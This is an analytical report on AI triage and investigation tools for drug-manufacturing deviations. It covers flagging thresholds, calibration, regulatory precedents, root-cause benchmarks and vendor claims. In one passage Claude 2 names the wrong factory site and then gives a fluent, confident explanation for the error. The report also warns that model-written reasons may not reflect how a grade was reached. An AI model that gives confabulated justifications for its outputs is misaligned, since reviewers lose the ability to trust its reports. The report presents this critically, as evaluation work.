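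A factory gains from having both a specialist and a model assess deviations, as long as they tend to miss different cases. People are inconsistent and do badly with rare events. A specialist who has graded 500 routine reports may well assume the next one is routine. The industry already plans for human weakness in other work. *Effects of the Annex 1 draft on 100% inspection of Parenterals*, on a draft of the EU's rules for sterile medicines, describes a requirement that people who inspect injectable drugs be qualified under worst-case conditions, such as fatigue at the end of a shift. These weaknesses are a reason not to rely on people alone, but they do not make a model better at recognising a kind of failure that was absent from its training data.

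People can also use facts that are not in the data. In the invented mixing case, the deviation report did not mention that the roster gave one operator two rooms, and the team learned this by asking her. Connecting the tool to the roster, the maintenance log and other records could help it find such facts, since software could search more records in a minute than a specialist could read in a week. But it would still miss facts that nobody has written down. A specialist has an advantage here only if they go and look or ask someone, rather than grading the report from the same text as the model.

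The argument from accountability is that a person, unlike software, can answer for a decision. A Qualified Person's name is on the batch certificate. An inspector can ask them why they certified the batch, and they could lose their licence over the decision.

However, a person can sign off a decision without checking it properly. Suppose that a specialist in the invented factory receives eight proposed grades a day and approves each one after 30 seconds. The records would show eight human decisions, but the specialist would have spent only four minutes on them. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking, makes this more likely, and at Bhandari's packaging site people signed off every wrong grade. This is the most damaging of the replies, because accountability alone does nothing for the patient. It gives a person a reason to check, which helps only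 if they also have the time, the knowledge and the authority to refuse. Accountability also does not require a person to make each decision, since a company could hold a named manager responsible for how well the tool performs over a year.

Finally, colleagues can question a person's judgement. A manager who doubts a grade can ask the specialist for her reasons, mention a fact she missed and see whether she changes her mind. But people do invent reasons afterwards, and in one respect a static, deterministic model is easier to question. An analyst can change "washing area" to "filling area" in a report, run the model again to see whether the grade changes, and repeat this with 200 other words, which would be impractical with a specialist. This is a better way to find out what drives a grade than asking a specialist for her reasons, but someone still has to reason from what is known about the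 product to decide whether the grade was right for this batch.

Models keep improving, which poses a challenge to all these arguments. FDA's draft guidance anticipates control strategies that rely more and more on process models. A defence of human decisions based only on the mistakes today's software makes will probably weaken over time.

AI tools will improve before factories can prove that they have. Suppose a new grading tool misses no more than 1% of critical deviations. To show that with 95% confidence, the example factory would have to test it on about 300 critical deviations that were new to the tool, with no misses. At 60 critical deviations a year, that is five years' worth, and the supplier may have replaced the model several times by then.

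### Where machines already decide

Drug factories already let machines make many small decisions without asking anyone. In three areas, regulators have accepted this or set conditions for it.

#### Automated visual inspection

Manufacturers of injectable drugs have to inspect every filled container for particles, cracks and other defects. A machine can photograph each container and reject the defective ones. Production moves too fast for a person to approve each rejection.

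According to PDA Letter, a publication of the Parenteral Drug Association, Annex 1, the EU's rules for sterile medicines, requires the manufacturer to show that an automated inspection machine detects known defects at least as well as manual inspection does. Staff must also challenge the machine with representative defects before start-up and at regular intervals during the batch. For example, a technician can feed in containers with known flaws and count how many the machine rejects. These containers may be real rejects or artificial ones, according to *Q&As on Automated Visual Inspection (AVI)*, as long as they behave as the real product would under that kind of inspection.

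The usual complaint about automated inspection machines is that they reject too many containers. *Automated Visual Inspection* (2025) explains that they can detect much smaller particles than people can and may have trouble with air bubbles, so they reject containers that a human inspector would pass. This wastes medicine and money, but rejecting a good container is safer than passing a defective one. If a machine fails its challenge, trained people can inspect the containers by eye. The inspection results go into the batch record, which people review before a Qualified Person certifies the batch.

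#### Closed-loop process control

In closed-loop control, software reads a sensor and adjusts the equipment by itself. A controller on the invented factory's granule dryer might change the air temperature several hundred times in a shift, always keeping it between 58 and 62°C.

FDA's draft guidance describes when minor adjustments like these do not typically need extra approval from the quality unit:

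- The adjustments stay within limits that the manufacturer has set in advance and justified scientifically.
- The quality unit has approved those limits in the master production record and the control strategy.
- The quality unit reviews the production data before it approves or rejects the batch.

People therefore make two decisions, one on the range and one on the batch, and the controller handles everything in between. The draft is not binding, but it gives a sensible account of how people can delegate a decision and still control it.

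Because of problems like the clumping powder, FDA expects manufacturers to combine process models with measurements or tests of the material rather than rely on a model alone. Regulatory Focus' *Advanced manufacturing* (2025) reports that industry has contested this. FDA has the stronger argument for now, since a model that never receives a measurement of the powder cannot detect that the powder has changed.

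Few approved drug applications include process models. *FDA review details use of manufacturing process models in drug applications* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that an FDA review found them in at least 15 approved applications from eight companies between 2012 and 2025. Eleven involved continuous manufacturing, in which material flows through the equipment without stopping between steps. Ajaz Hussain, a former FDA official, told Eglovitch that companies have used such models for "diversion logic", which steers suspect material out of the production stream. He also called 15 applications in 13 years "progress" but "still an outlier".

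#### Real-time release testing

A manufacturer normally tests samples of the finished product before release. With real-time release testing, it uses measurements made during production instead. EMA's *Guideline on Real Time Release Testing* (2025) allows these measurements to replace some or all of the specific tests on the finished product. The name is misleading because a person, not a computer, still decides afterwards whether to release the batch.

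The clearest case is a drug that the manufacturer sterilises in its final container. If one vial in every 1,000 is contaminated and the laboratory tests 20, the chance of finding a contaminated vial is about 2%, so a passed test is very weak evidence that the batch is sterile. Records of the steriliser's temperature, pressure and time are better evidence. The European Commission's *Annex 17* (2018) permits release based on these records once regulators have approved the approach. It requires at least two independent systems to check the sterilisation record, which can be two people or a validated computer system and one person.

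Annex 17 requires any real-time release to use measurements that accurately predict the properties of the finished product, and to have a contingency procedure for when a sensor or other equipment fails. The procedure does not apply when the real-time results themselves fail or are heading towards failure. In that case, the manufacturer may not test the finished product and use that result instead. It has to investigate and take the findings into account when deciding on the batch. EMA's *Draft guideline on real time release testing* makes clear that a Qualified Person remains responsible for the release in the EU.

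#### Why deviations are harder

Regulators could accept these uses because each machine has a narrow output, its error can be measured, and the factory has a tested procedure for when it fails. Many of the systems run on fixed rules or well-understood physics rather than on models trained from examples, so their record only partly supports the use of AI.

A tool that grades deviations has a narrow output too, since it can propose only three grades, but its error is much harder to measure. Two competent specialists can disagree about whether a mixing overrun is minor or major, whereas a vial containing a glass fragment is defective whoever inspects it. Known critical deviations are also scarce, while a technician can make new flawed vials whenever the old ones wear out. The fallback is for specialists to grade deviations themselves, which works only if they have stayed in practice.

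## Sorting deviations by severity and urgency

Triage sorts deviations by severity, meaning how much harm they could do, and by urgency, meaning how soon someone has to act. The two often don't match. In the invented tablet factory, a critical deviation on a batch already on hold can wait until the afternoon, but if a batch is due to ship at noon, someone has to act on even a probably minor deviation before then.

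Urgency is easier to automate than severity because it depends mostly on facts in the factory's systems, such as whether the batch is on hold, when the next step is due, and how long a half-finished material will keep. Fixed rules can determine urgency from these facts. Severity depends on what happened, which someone has described in a few lines of text, so a trained model might help assess it.

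### From the mixing room to the specialist

Suppose the invented factory has a triage tool on the night the mixer runs for 21 minutes. When the operator saves the deviation record, the tool copies her description and the structured fields: product, batch, room, equipment, measured value and limit. If a required field is empty, the tool returns the record to her. *A Multi-Model AI Framework for a More Robust Deviation Management*, a proposal from the software vendor Entefy, suggests also scoring how complete and clear the description is.

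The tool then cleans the text. In *Can Foundational Large Language Models Assist with Conducting Pharmaceuticals Manufacturing Investigations?*, Salami, Smith-Goettler and Yadav (2024) only removed extra spaces and changed everything to lower case. In *NLP of CGMP Inspectional Observations*, Henderson and Wang also reduced words to their stems, corrected scanning errors and dropped common words. Heavy cleaning can change the meaning of the text. Many standard lists of common words include "not", and removing it turns "did not exceed limit" into "did exceed limit".

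Next, the model estimates a probability for each grade. For the mixer it might return minor 60%, major 39% and critical 1%.

Hard rules then check the structured fields and override the model where necessary. Mixing time is a critical process parameter and the run exceeded its limit, so a rule sets the grade to at least major. Another rule always raises use of a rejected ingredient to critical. A plant that makes injectable medicines would do the same for a failed sterility test. The rules should only raise grades, because a rule that lowered one could cancel a correct warning. They should also rely on coded fields where possible, since a text search for "sterility" also finds "sterility test passed".

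Rules can also handle repeat deviations, if the factory defines what counts as one. In *A systematic approach to classify and reduce recurrent deviations*, Carneiro, Miguéis and colleagues worked with a Portuguese drug maker and counted a deviation as recurrent if it happened more than once within 12 months. Other rules limit who can do each task. According to *Neuro-Symbolic Agents for Regulated Process Automation* (2026), which argues for combining learned models with explicit rules, the person who investigates a deviation cannot also approve the resulting CAPA. A tool that assigns work must follow that rule regardless of its model's confidence.

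Finally, the tool sends the record to the specialist with a proposed grade of major, the rule that produced it, the model's three probabilities, the words that influenced them most, and the deadline for acting. The tool also flags the record for a senior specialist to review in depth that day, because a 1% chance of a critical deviation is above the factory's threshold. If the tool cannot process a record, perhaps because the description is in another language, it should pass the record on without a grade.

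### Trained classifier or prompted language model

A simple text classifier gives each word a weight, adds up the weights and converts the total into a probability. The weights are parameters that training adjusts. In an invented example, every record starts at −4.5, "rejected" adds 2.0 and "ingredient" adds 1.0. A record containing both words totals −1.5, which the standard formula, 1 / (1 + e^1.5), converts to an 18% probability that the deviation is critical.

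A prompted language model needs no such training. A developer writes instructions that define minor, major and critical, perhaps adds a few examples, and asks the model to grade the new record.

| | Trained classifier | Prompted language model |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | The same text gets the same score as long as the version stays fixed | The grade can vary between runs unless the operator switches off random word choice and controls the version |
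| Data needed to build it | Many graded records, including enough critical ones | Written definitions and a few examples |
| Data needed to test it | Graded records that are new to the model | The same |
| Probability | Comes directly from the calculation, but needs checking against real outcomes | A percentage written in the answer is generated text and needs even more checking |
| Explanation | Word weights, or an estimate of how much each word contributed | Fluent reasons that may not reflect how the model reached the grade |
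| Critical use under draft Annex 22 | Allowed if static and deterministic | Excluded |

The language model's advantage is largest where data are scarcest, as with critical deviations. But it only reduces the number of graded records needed to build the tool, and a manufacturer still needs graded records to test either kind of tool.

For classifiers too complex to inspect word by word, Niazi names two explanation methods, SHAP and LIME. SHAP divides the score among the words according to how much each one contributed. LIME changes the text many times, records how the score changes, and fits a simple model to the results. Either method can reveal a bad reason for a score. If the name of the packaging hall lowered the score most, the specialist knows to disregard it.

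A language model's explanation can make an error more convincing. Salami and colleagues asked Anthropic's Claude 2 where a deviation had happened. The report did not name the site, but it mentioned a company's product and a contract manufacturer in a particular state. The model wrongly named the company's own site in that state and, when asked, gave a coherent explanation of how it had made the connection. A triage tool that filled in its own fields this way could send a record to the wrong factory.

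Developers can also combine the two approaches by training a language model on graded reports so that it returns a score instead of text. The most accurate model in the hospital study described below works this way. It is unclear whether an inspector applying draft Annex 22 would accept this kind of model for a critical use.

### How small a risk deserves a flag

Many classifiers output the most likely grade. Critical deviations are so rare that this grade is almost never critical, so the factory needs a threshold that accounts for the consequences of each kind of error.

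Let p be the probability that a deviation is critical. C_review is the cost of an in-depth review that turns out to be unnecessary, and C_miss is the cost of leaving a critical deviation unflagged. Flagging a record has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_review. Leaving it unflagged has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Flagging is cheaper when:

p > C_review / (C_review + C_miss)

If a miss costs 200 times as much as an unneeded review, the threshold is 1/201, or about 0.5%. The tool should therefore flag the mixer record, even though its estimated chance of being critical is only 1%. The formula leaves out the cost of reviewing truly critical deviations because the factory has to review those anyway.

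C_miss is hard to estimate. It is much less than the cost of a recall, since a specialist, a laboratory test or the Qualified Person may still catch the problem. Suppose one miss in 50 leads to harm that the factory considers equivalent to 10,000 reviews. The average harm from a miss is then equivalent to 200 reviews. A more pessimistic head of quality who assumes that one miss in ten leads to such harm would get 1,000 reviews, and the threshold would fall to 0.1%.

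Every threshold for flagging records implies how many unneeded reviews equal one missed critical deviation, even if nobody has calculated the number. Some people will object to putting patients and staff time on the same scale, but any choice of threshold does this. A factory that flags records only when the probability of a critical deviation is above 5% treats one missed critical deviation as equal to 19 unneeded reviews. If it waits for 50%, it treats a missed critical deviation as equal to one unneeded review.

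The formula also needs probabilities that match reality. If the model gives 1,000 records a 0.5% chance of being critical, about five of them should be critical. Because severe cases are rare, developers often balance the training data by removing ordinary cases or adding copies or artificial examples of severe ones, and the model's probabilities then no longer match the real rates. Wang, Coiera and colleagues (2017), in *Using multiclass classification to automate the identification of patient safety incident reports*, trained their severity model on a balanced set of 1,160 reports.

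Balancing the training data helps a model recognize critical deviations, but it also makes the model overestimate their probability. If half the training records are critical and only 3% of real ones are, an output of 50% corresponds to a real probability of about 3%. To correct this, the developer multiplies the model's odds, p / (1 − p), by the real ratio of critical to non-critical deviations, which is 60/1,940 at the invented factory. A real probability of 0.5% corresponds to an uncorrected output of about 14%, so applying the 0.5% threshold to uncorrected outputs would flag far too many records.

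A confidence cut-off is a poor substitute for this calculation. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence in Quality Audits of Oral Solid Dosage Manufacturing Facilities* (Jayaprakash Narayanan, Dhanabal and colleagues, 2026) describes WinAI, a tool that grades factory audit findings. It requires human review when the text model's score falls below 0.65 or when the model predicts a high-risk grade. Review is therefore not required when the model grades a critical finding as minor with a score of 0.65 or higher, which is the most dangerous mistake it can make.

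### Two settings for the same factory

Suppose the invented factory tries its tool at two thresholds on 2,000 deviations from one year. Setting A has the higher threshold, so it flags fewer records. The harm from errors is measured in units of one unneeded review.

| | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| Critical deviations found, out of 60 | 57 | 59 |
| False flags | 388 | 776 |
| Total flagged | 445 | 835 |
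| Share of flagged records that are critical | 13% | 7% |
| Sensitivity (share of critical deviations flagged) | 95% | 98% |
| Specificity (share of non-critical deviations left unflagged) | 80% | 60% |
| Total cost if a miss costs 100 reviews | 688 | 876 |
| Total cost if a miss costs 200 reviews | 988 | 976 |
| Total cost if a miss costs 500 reviews | 1,888 | 1,276 |

Setting B finds two more critical deviations than setting A but raises 388 more false flags, or 194 for each additional critical deviation. Setting B is therefore better only if missing a critical deviation is worse than 194 unnecessary reviews. If a miss is counted as equal to 200 reviews, the two settings are practically tied. This agrees with the threshold formula, since two of the 390 records that only setting B flags are critical, which is one in 195, or about 0.5%.

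Most flags are false under either setting, which is normal when a tool is used to detect something rare. In setting A, a specialist reviews about seven false flags for each critical case. That may be worthwhile, but the factory should tell its specialists to expect it, or they may conclude that the tool is broken.

The costs apply only if every flagged record is reviewed. If the senior specialist has time for two in-depth reviews on each of 250 working days, the factory can handle 500 a year. Setting A stays within that limit. Setting B would leave 335 flagged records waiting by the end of the year, some of which could be critical, so the factory would have to find more reviewers before choosing it.

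The manufacturer could also review every deviation in depth without a tool. If those reviews caught every critical deviation, there would be 1,940 unneeded reviews and no misses. This would be better than setting B if one miss were considered worse than 1,164 unneeded reviews. Alternatively, specialists who read the unflagged records carefully might catch half of the tool's misses. Each miss by the tool would then count as 100 unneeded reviews instead of 200, making setting A clearly better, as long as the lack of a flag didn't make the specialists read less carefully.

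A difference of two critical deviations could easily be due to chance. A factory also can't tell whether either setting is an improvement if it has never measured how many critical deviations its specialists miss today.

### What published tests have found

Few tests of software that grades the severity of drug-manufacturing deviations have been published. Much of the work on deviation text is about other tasks, such as finding root causes, the subject of *Text Analytics to Inform Deviation Root Cause Analysis in Biomanufacturing*, an MIT thesis written with the drug maker Amgen. *Applying AI/ML to Deviation Trend Analysis* (Coyne, 2026) describes a tool at Eli Lilly that groups similar deviations and leaves an expert to judge whether a group is a real trend. Coyne gives no error rates for the tool.

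WinAI does a similar task, but it grades audit findings rather than deviations. It combines a text model with fixed rules and uses five severity levels. Jayaprakash Narayanan and colleagues had two qualified auditors grade 266 findings and compared the tool's grades with theirs. They report 95.3% accuracy on findings held back from training, but their results table shows the tool agreeing with the auditors on only 81 of 92 findings, or 88%. In that table, the tool found eight of the nine critical findings and graded the ninth as major. The table is also hard to reconcile with the study's design, which should have held back about 40 findings, and its caption calls the values "representative".

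A bigger weakness is that 254 of the 266 findings were simulated. An invented critical finding will probably sound critical, but an operator's night-shift report of a critical deviation may not. WinAI also reserves its top level for confirmed harm to a product or patient. An auditor may be able to confirm such harm, but a specialist grading a deviation the next morning usually can't.

Henderson and Wang, who were research fellows at FDA, sorted 17,390 real observations by the agency's inspectors into two classes, one 23 times as large as the other. A simple word-counting classifier had a sensitivity (recall) of 82%, and 63% of its flags were correct. A more complex model, Longformer, scored 0.98 out of 1 on F1, which combines those two measures, but only 0.72 on a measure of how well it separated the classes, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Henderson and Wang do not state in their slides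 which class the F1 score describes. A model that put every observation in the larger class would also score 0.98 for that class, so Longformer's score may mean very little. The slides include a disclaimer that the findings are not FDA policy.

Salami and colleagues, who work at Merck, tested three language models on 20 real deviation reports. One of the five tasks was to say whether the event had affected the quality of the batch, which is close to a severity question. GPT-4 and Claude 2 did better than GPT-3.5 on this and three other tasks, and all three models found every date. But the models read finished investigation reports, which typically include an assessment of the effect on quality, so the task tested whether a model can find a judgement people have already made. All three models are also several generations old.

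#### The nearest well-tested case

Hospitals have a similar problem on a larger scale. Their staff report incidents in free text, and a few specialists decide which ones need a full investigation. Researchers have worked on automating this since at least 2012, when Ong, Magrabi and Coiera trained simple classifiers to detect the most dangerous events (*Automated identification of extreme-risk events in clinical incident reports*).

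The strongest recent test is in *Machine Learning to Prioritize High-Severity Patient Safety Events for Institutional Investigation* (Chen, Islam and colleagues, 2026). It used 101,239 reports from a Canadian health system, of which 1,037 (1%) were high-severity. Specialists had screened the reports, and a committee had graded the ones they passed on. The researchers trained several models on most of the reports and tested them on the remaining 20%, which contained about 20,000 reports and 207 severe cases.

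The researchers compared two ways of training a model: classification, in which it learns to assign each report to a category, and ranking, in which it learns from comparisons between reports which should come higher on the list. They measured performance by average precision, which reaches 1 only if every severe report comes above all the others. The best of the simple word-counting classifiers scored 0.49. Llama 3.1, a language model with eight billion parameters, scored 0.70 when trained to classify and 0.89 when trained to rank.

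The ranking model placed 77% of the severe cases in its top 200. Sorting the same reports by the grades hospital staff had given them placed 21% of them there. The study's abstract reports 83% for the model, but on a smaller set in which 39% of reports were severe. The 77% is more relevant to a manufacturer, since critical deviations are rare in factories too. The researchers also trained the model on older reports and tested it on the newest ones, where its average precision was 0.92.

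The comparison with staff grades is less impressive than it looks. If staff choose from only a few grades, many reports share a grade, and their order within it is arbitrary. More importantly, the study compared the model with the people who wrote the reports, not with the specialists who screen them. The specialists' choices also determined which reports the committee graded. Chen and colleagues treated all the others as non-severe, so the model got no credit for finding a severe report that the specialists had missed.

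The results may not carry over to drug factories. A hospital report often includes the outcome, such as a patient's death, while a deviation report such as "Blend ran 21 minutes" contains no word for harm because nobody knows the consequences yet. Ranking also produces scores rather than probabilities, so a factory would have to convert the scores before using the cost formula. The study measured results only down to position 200, so it does not show how long the list would have to be to include 95% of severe cases, as setting A does.

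### When the past grades are wrong

All these measures of accuracy treat someone's grade as the right answer. Kern and Schneider (2020), in *Criticality classifications of deviations*, call correct and consistent grading "a constant challenge" and warn of differences between individual quality staff and between Qualified Persons. *Automatic Incident Triage in Radiation Oncology Incident Learning System*, a study of 800 radiotherapy reports, calls triage very subjective. An expert panel gave each report a single grade, so the researchers could not measure how often a second panel would have disagreed.

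A manufacturer can measure how consistently its specialists grade deviations before it trains a model. In a hypothetical exercise, two specialists from different sites each grade the same 200 records without seeing the original grades. They agree on 180, or 90%, but if they grade most records as minor, they might agree on 75% by chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible: (0.90 − 0.75) / (1 − 0.75) = 0.6. With a kappa that low, the sites should agree on their definitions before training. A model trained on both sites' grades would learn a mixture of two standards and might use the site's name to predict the grade.

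Critical deviations misgraded as minor are harder to find, because usually nobody investigates a minor deviation. Suppose the invented factory has 70 critical deviations a year, 10 of which are recorded as minor. A tool that finds 57 of the 60 known ones appears to have a sensitivity of 95%. If it flags only two of the hidden 10, because it was trained on similar mistakes, its true sensitivity is 59 out of 70, or 84%. Testing against the recorded grades would not reveal this, so the factory has to have experts regrade a random sample of minor deviations.

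Sometimes a report's text contradicts its severity grade. In *Revealing the hidden harms in end-of-life care*, researchers changed the recorded severity of reports about injectable medicines when the free text described harm to patients or families. A manufacturer can look for similar contradictions by running a trial version of its model on past records and asking a specialist to read those where the model's prediction differs most from the recorded grade. This takes little effort, but it won't find mistakes that the model has learned to repeat.

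A deviation's grade can also change during the investigation, for example from minor to critical once the laboratory results arrive. The final grade is usually the better one to train on, but the developer has to pair it with the record's text as it stood at triage. Records often accumulate text as the investigation proceeds, and a model trained on the finished version learns to rely on phrases such as "batch rejected", which are not there at triage. A tool trained this way usually does very well on closed records and much worse on new ones.

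The wording of a report depends on who writes it as well as on what happened. *A pathway from fragmentation to interoperability through standards-based enterprise architecture* cites a study of about 2,900 US incident reports that found major inconsistencies, and notes that narrative text varies especially between institutions. Outside medicine, *Beyond Pareto Analysis*, which ranks deviations in car manufacturing using process data and text, found that text quality had a large effect on performance. A drug maker should therefore calculate the model's sensitivity separately for each site, shift and language where there are enough reports to do so. It can also have several people describe the same event and check whether the model's grade changes.

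Finally, staff have a reason to choose a lower grade, because grading a deviation as minor is the quickest way to meet the closing dates that Mayer-Negm's interviewees complained about. Signs of this would be a falling share of major deviations at the end of each quarter, or managers lowering grades just before a deadline, with no matching fall in rejected batches or complaints. A model trained on such grades would apply the same leniency all year round. Once the model is in use, operators may also learn which words trigger a flag and write "residue" instead of "contamination". Hard rules based on measured values, such as the 21 minutes in the mixer's log, are the best protection against this because they don't depend on how the operator words the report.

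## Drafting investigations and suggesting causes

Once the specialist has graded the mixing overrun as major, someone has to find out why it happened and write a report. A language model can help by finding similar past cases, summarising the record, drafting the description of the event, proposing causes and suggesting corrective actions. The later tasks on that list are harder to check. A supervisor who was on shift can tell within minutes whether a description is right, but a wrong cause can go unnoticed until another overrun happens.

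### From old records to a linked draft

Keyword searches miss old records that describe the same problem in different words. An embedding model gets around this by converting each record into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Salami and colleagues, the Merck group that tested language models on 20 deviation reports, used vectors of 1,536 numbers.

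Software usually compares two vectors by their cosine similarity. It multiplies them number by number, adds up the products and divides the total by the two vectors' lengths:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

In an invented example with only two numbers per vector, the new deviation is (4, 3) and two old cases are (3, 4) and (0, 5). All three vectors have length 5. The first old case scores (12 + 12) / 25 = 0.96 and the second scores (0 + 15) / 25 = 0.60, so the search ranks the first one higher.

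These scores are useful mainly for ranking cases. Salami and colleagues found that many pairs of mostly unrelated deviations scored around 0.9, because every text described an incident in the same industry. A score of 0.9 therefore doesn't mean two events are 90% alike. A tool that always fetches the three nearest cases will do so even when none of them is relevant.

Many systems add a keyword search, which is better for exact identifiers such as equipment numbers. "Mixer 12" and "Mixer 13", for example, can have almost the same vector. Filters can limit the search to one product or period. The software then gives the language model the retrieved text and the new record, and the model writes a draft with a link beside each statement. Developers call this retrieval-augmented generation.

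| Link to | What the reviewer can check | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The batch record | Whether the draft has the right times, quantities and batch numbers | Whether the original entries were right |
| A past deviation | Whether the case exists and involved the same equipment | Whether its recorded cause was correct |
| A procedure | Whether the limit in the draft applied on that day | Whether staff followed the procedure |
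| A maintenance log or test result | Whether there is physical evidence for the proposed cause | Whether that fault caused this event |
| A completed CAPA | Whether anyone confirmed that the action worked | Whether it would work against a different cause |

### Three old cases of operator error

In the invented factory, the night operator reports that the blend ran for 21 minutes because she came back late from the next room. The tool uses her description to search the closed deviations and returns three from other mixers, each with a long mixing time and a late operator. Investigators closed all three as "operator error" and retrained the person. The tool cites these cases to propose operator error again and suggests retraining, with a working link for every statement.

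Nobody had connected the mixer's maintenance log to the tool, so the tool never read an entry from five months earlier. In it, a technician noted that a contact in the timer was sticking, so that the buzzer sounded but the motor kept running. He ordered a new part, but nobody fitted it. A working timer would have stopped the motor on time even with the operator in the next room.

The search worked as intended, since the four descriptions are alike. But an operator describes what she saw, so her description of a late return and a long run would be the same whether the timer had failed or someone had set it wrongly. Similarity between reports is therefore weak evidence of a shared cause. In their small set, Salami and colleagues found two deviations that had very similar vectors because both involved particle alarms set off by false rejects, yet their root causes were different.

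The old conclusions may also be wrong, perhaps because the earlier investigators were short of time and never checked a maintenance log either. If the specialist accepts the draft, the factory will have four cases of operator error on file, and the next search will make that explanation look even better supported. Investigators copied from old reports before they had AI, but a tool can repeat one poor conclusion at every site that shares the database.

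The three old cases are still useful, but as evidence against the tool's suggestion. If the factory has retrained three operators and mixing still overruns, retraining probably isn't the answer. A tool that suggests the most common past action will suggest it anyway. The factory should store the result of each CAPA's effectiveness check and show it next to the suggestion, so that the specialist reads "retraining, tried three times, overruns continued" instead of just "retraining". It should also label each old cause as confirmed by a test, inferred or assumed.

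Requiring links to sources would not have been enough to prevent the mistake. In *Transforming Pharmaceutical Quality with GAMP® AI Guardrails*, Stoop and Walia (2026) propose that software block any factual claim that lacks a link to a validated source. But they count closed investigations with quality approval as validated sources, so a wrong cause approved years ago would pass. They would also score data from 0 to 100 for fitness before the AI may use it. An old case would earn points for a complete audit trail and for matching the process under investigation, but not for having reached the right conclusion. Their framework does require experts to review the AI's hypotheses in the most serious cases, and it asks for alternative hypotheses when the model's confidence is moderate. Stoop and Walia report no test of the framework.

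### What companies say about their tools

Rick Jaenisch of the training organisation OpenBiopharma considers deviation management the most significant use of generative AI in the industry, according to PharmTech's *Manufacturing Intelligence Episode 1* (2026). Several companies have described generative AI tools for this purpose.

Roche presented its use of generative AI to speed up deviation handling at a workshop in Basel in September 2025. Busse, Mettler and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Manufacturing and Supply*, report that workshop participants, who included regulators, accepted such tools for supportive, non-critical steps. Their main example was drafting the first description of a deviation before anyone formally enters it in the quality management system. To catch invented content, participants recommended that two people check the text before submission. Drafting this early keeps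 the model out of the official record, but the factory has to save the operator's original notes as evidence, because the draft is only a version of them.

Merck, known as MSD outside the United States and Canada, has built a tool with Amazon's cloud business, AWS, for searching past deviations. Salami and Vyas describe it in a November 2025 post, *MSD explores applying generative AI to improve the deviation management process*. Staff can search by meaning, keyword and fields such as product line. A language model then summarises earlier investigations, points out patterns in their causes, and suggests next steps or gaps in what is known. The post lists over-reliance and outdated records as risks, and MSD mostly limits generated text to low-risk areas. The post describes a project with plans for a larger product, and its claims about time are goals rather than results.

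Catalent, a contract manufacturer with nearly 40 sites, launched a tool called Qai in June 2026. According to Catalent (2026), Qai helps identify root causes and develop CAPAs faster, and improves root-cause analysis "to reduce repeat deviations". Charlie Lickfold, the company's chief technology officer, was more modest, telling Pharma Manufacturing that Qai finds relevant past deviations and corrective actions, and that investigators decide on the final classification. He also said that Catalent tries to simplify a process before adding AI to it, which is sensible because drafting faster doesn't fix a bad investigation procedure.

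Arora describes a contract testing laboratory that used Microsoft's Copilot to draft reports from investigators' answers. The laboratory reportedly closed more deviations on time and finished investigations significantly faster. Faster writing alone could explain both results, even if investigators were no better at identifying causes. Arora also reports a better "CAPA effectiveness index", but this is less persuasive because the post doesn't explain how the laboratory calculated it.

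| Company | What the tool does | Who says so | Claimed saving | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roche | Speeds up deviation handling | Roche, as reported by Busse and colleagues | Self-reported, no figure | None described |
| MSD | Finds and summarises past cases, suggests next steps | Salami and Vyas, who work at MSD, writing with an AWS employee | A goal, not a result | None described |
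| Catalent | Finds past cases, helps with causes and CAPAs | Catalent and its technology chief | Self-reported, no figure | None described |
| Unnamed testing laboratory | Drafts reports with Copilot | Arora, on an industry society's blog | Self-reported, no figure | None described |

A comparison group would consist of similar deviations that staff investigated without the tool over the same period. Without that comparison, a fall in closing times could come from simpler deviations, extra staff or managers paying more attention during a pilot. Stoop and Walia mention a cut in diagnostic time of nearly 70%, but that figure comes from "comparable domains", not drug manufacturing.

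### How often root-cause assistants are right

None of these companies has given an accuracy figure for its tool's proposed causes. Salami and colleagues only asked models to extract the root cause from a finished report, and even then GPT-4 and Claude 2 sometimes gave a contributing factor instead.

The best measurements of how well AI assistants find causes come from online services made of many small programs, called microservices. When one program fails, the programs that depend on it produce errors, so the visible symptom is often in a different program from the fault. Researchers can introduce a known fault and see whether an assistant finds it.

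*Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 90 such failures, counting an answer as correct if the first component the model named was the root cause. Simple set-ups that let the model decide how to investigate were right in 65–77% of cases on average with three mid-tier models. Published assistants that followed procedures written by their designers were right in 16–53%, and methods without a language model in 6–39%. The best result was 89%, from OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol running in the coding tool Codex, at about 26 cents and under five minutes per case.

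One failure closely resembles the mixing example. A shopping-cart program began to fail because a stock-checking program it relied on, called "inventory", had become unreachable. Inventory produced no errors. The decisive evidence was in the cart's log, where lines about refused connections to inventory rose from 43 before the fault to 609 during it. An assistant called Flow-of-Action selected a standard procedure that had no step for reading logs, and wrongly identified the cart as the cause. The simple set-ups found the log lines and correctly identified inventory.

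Written procedures can still help. *Beyond Microservices* (2026) reports that in its original tests, Flow-of-Action raised accuracy from about 35% with a plain agent to 64%. Bi and colleagues had to rebuild it from its published description. The original alerts had included the type of fault, but they withheld this because it would have revealed the answer. They also tested only 2026 models, and weaker models may need more guidance. A drug factory could give its tool a minimum list of records to read and let it look further.

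Weaker models can also be less consistent from run to run. GPT-6 Luna, one of the mid-tier models, scored 62%, 69% and 76% in three runs of Codex on the same 90 cases. In the two set-ups that let the model query the data repeatedly, Luna was inconsistent on about a third of the cases, solving them in some runs but not in others. GPT-6.1 Sol was inconsistent on only 7–8%. An investigator using a weaker model could therefore get a different cause by running the same case again.

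Accuracy also depends heavily on the test. *From General Agents to RCA Experts* (2026) reports an average accuracy of 36.1% across several models, and 51.2% at best, on two collections of failures that Bi and colleagues also used. Bi and colleagues tested newer models and removed flawed cases, so the gap has more than one possible explanation. In one error from the earlier study, an agent blamed the measurement that jumped most, which was a downstream symptom, not the cause.

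Even so, progress has been fast. *Recommending Root-Cause and Mitigation Steps for Cloud Incidents using Large Language Models* (2023) described Microsoft's tests of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on more than 40,000 incidents, with the engineers responsible judging how useful the suggestions were. When researchers later released OpenRCA, a public set of 335 failures, the best model solved about 11%, according to *Beyond Microservices*. But *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026) cites a study of five models in which the models' main types of failure persisted in the stronger ones, and better prompts alone did not remove them.

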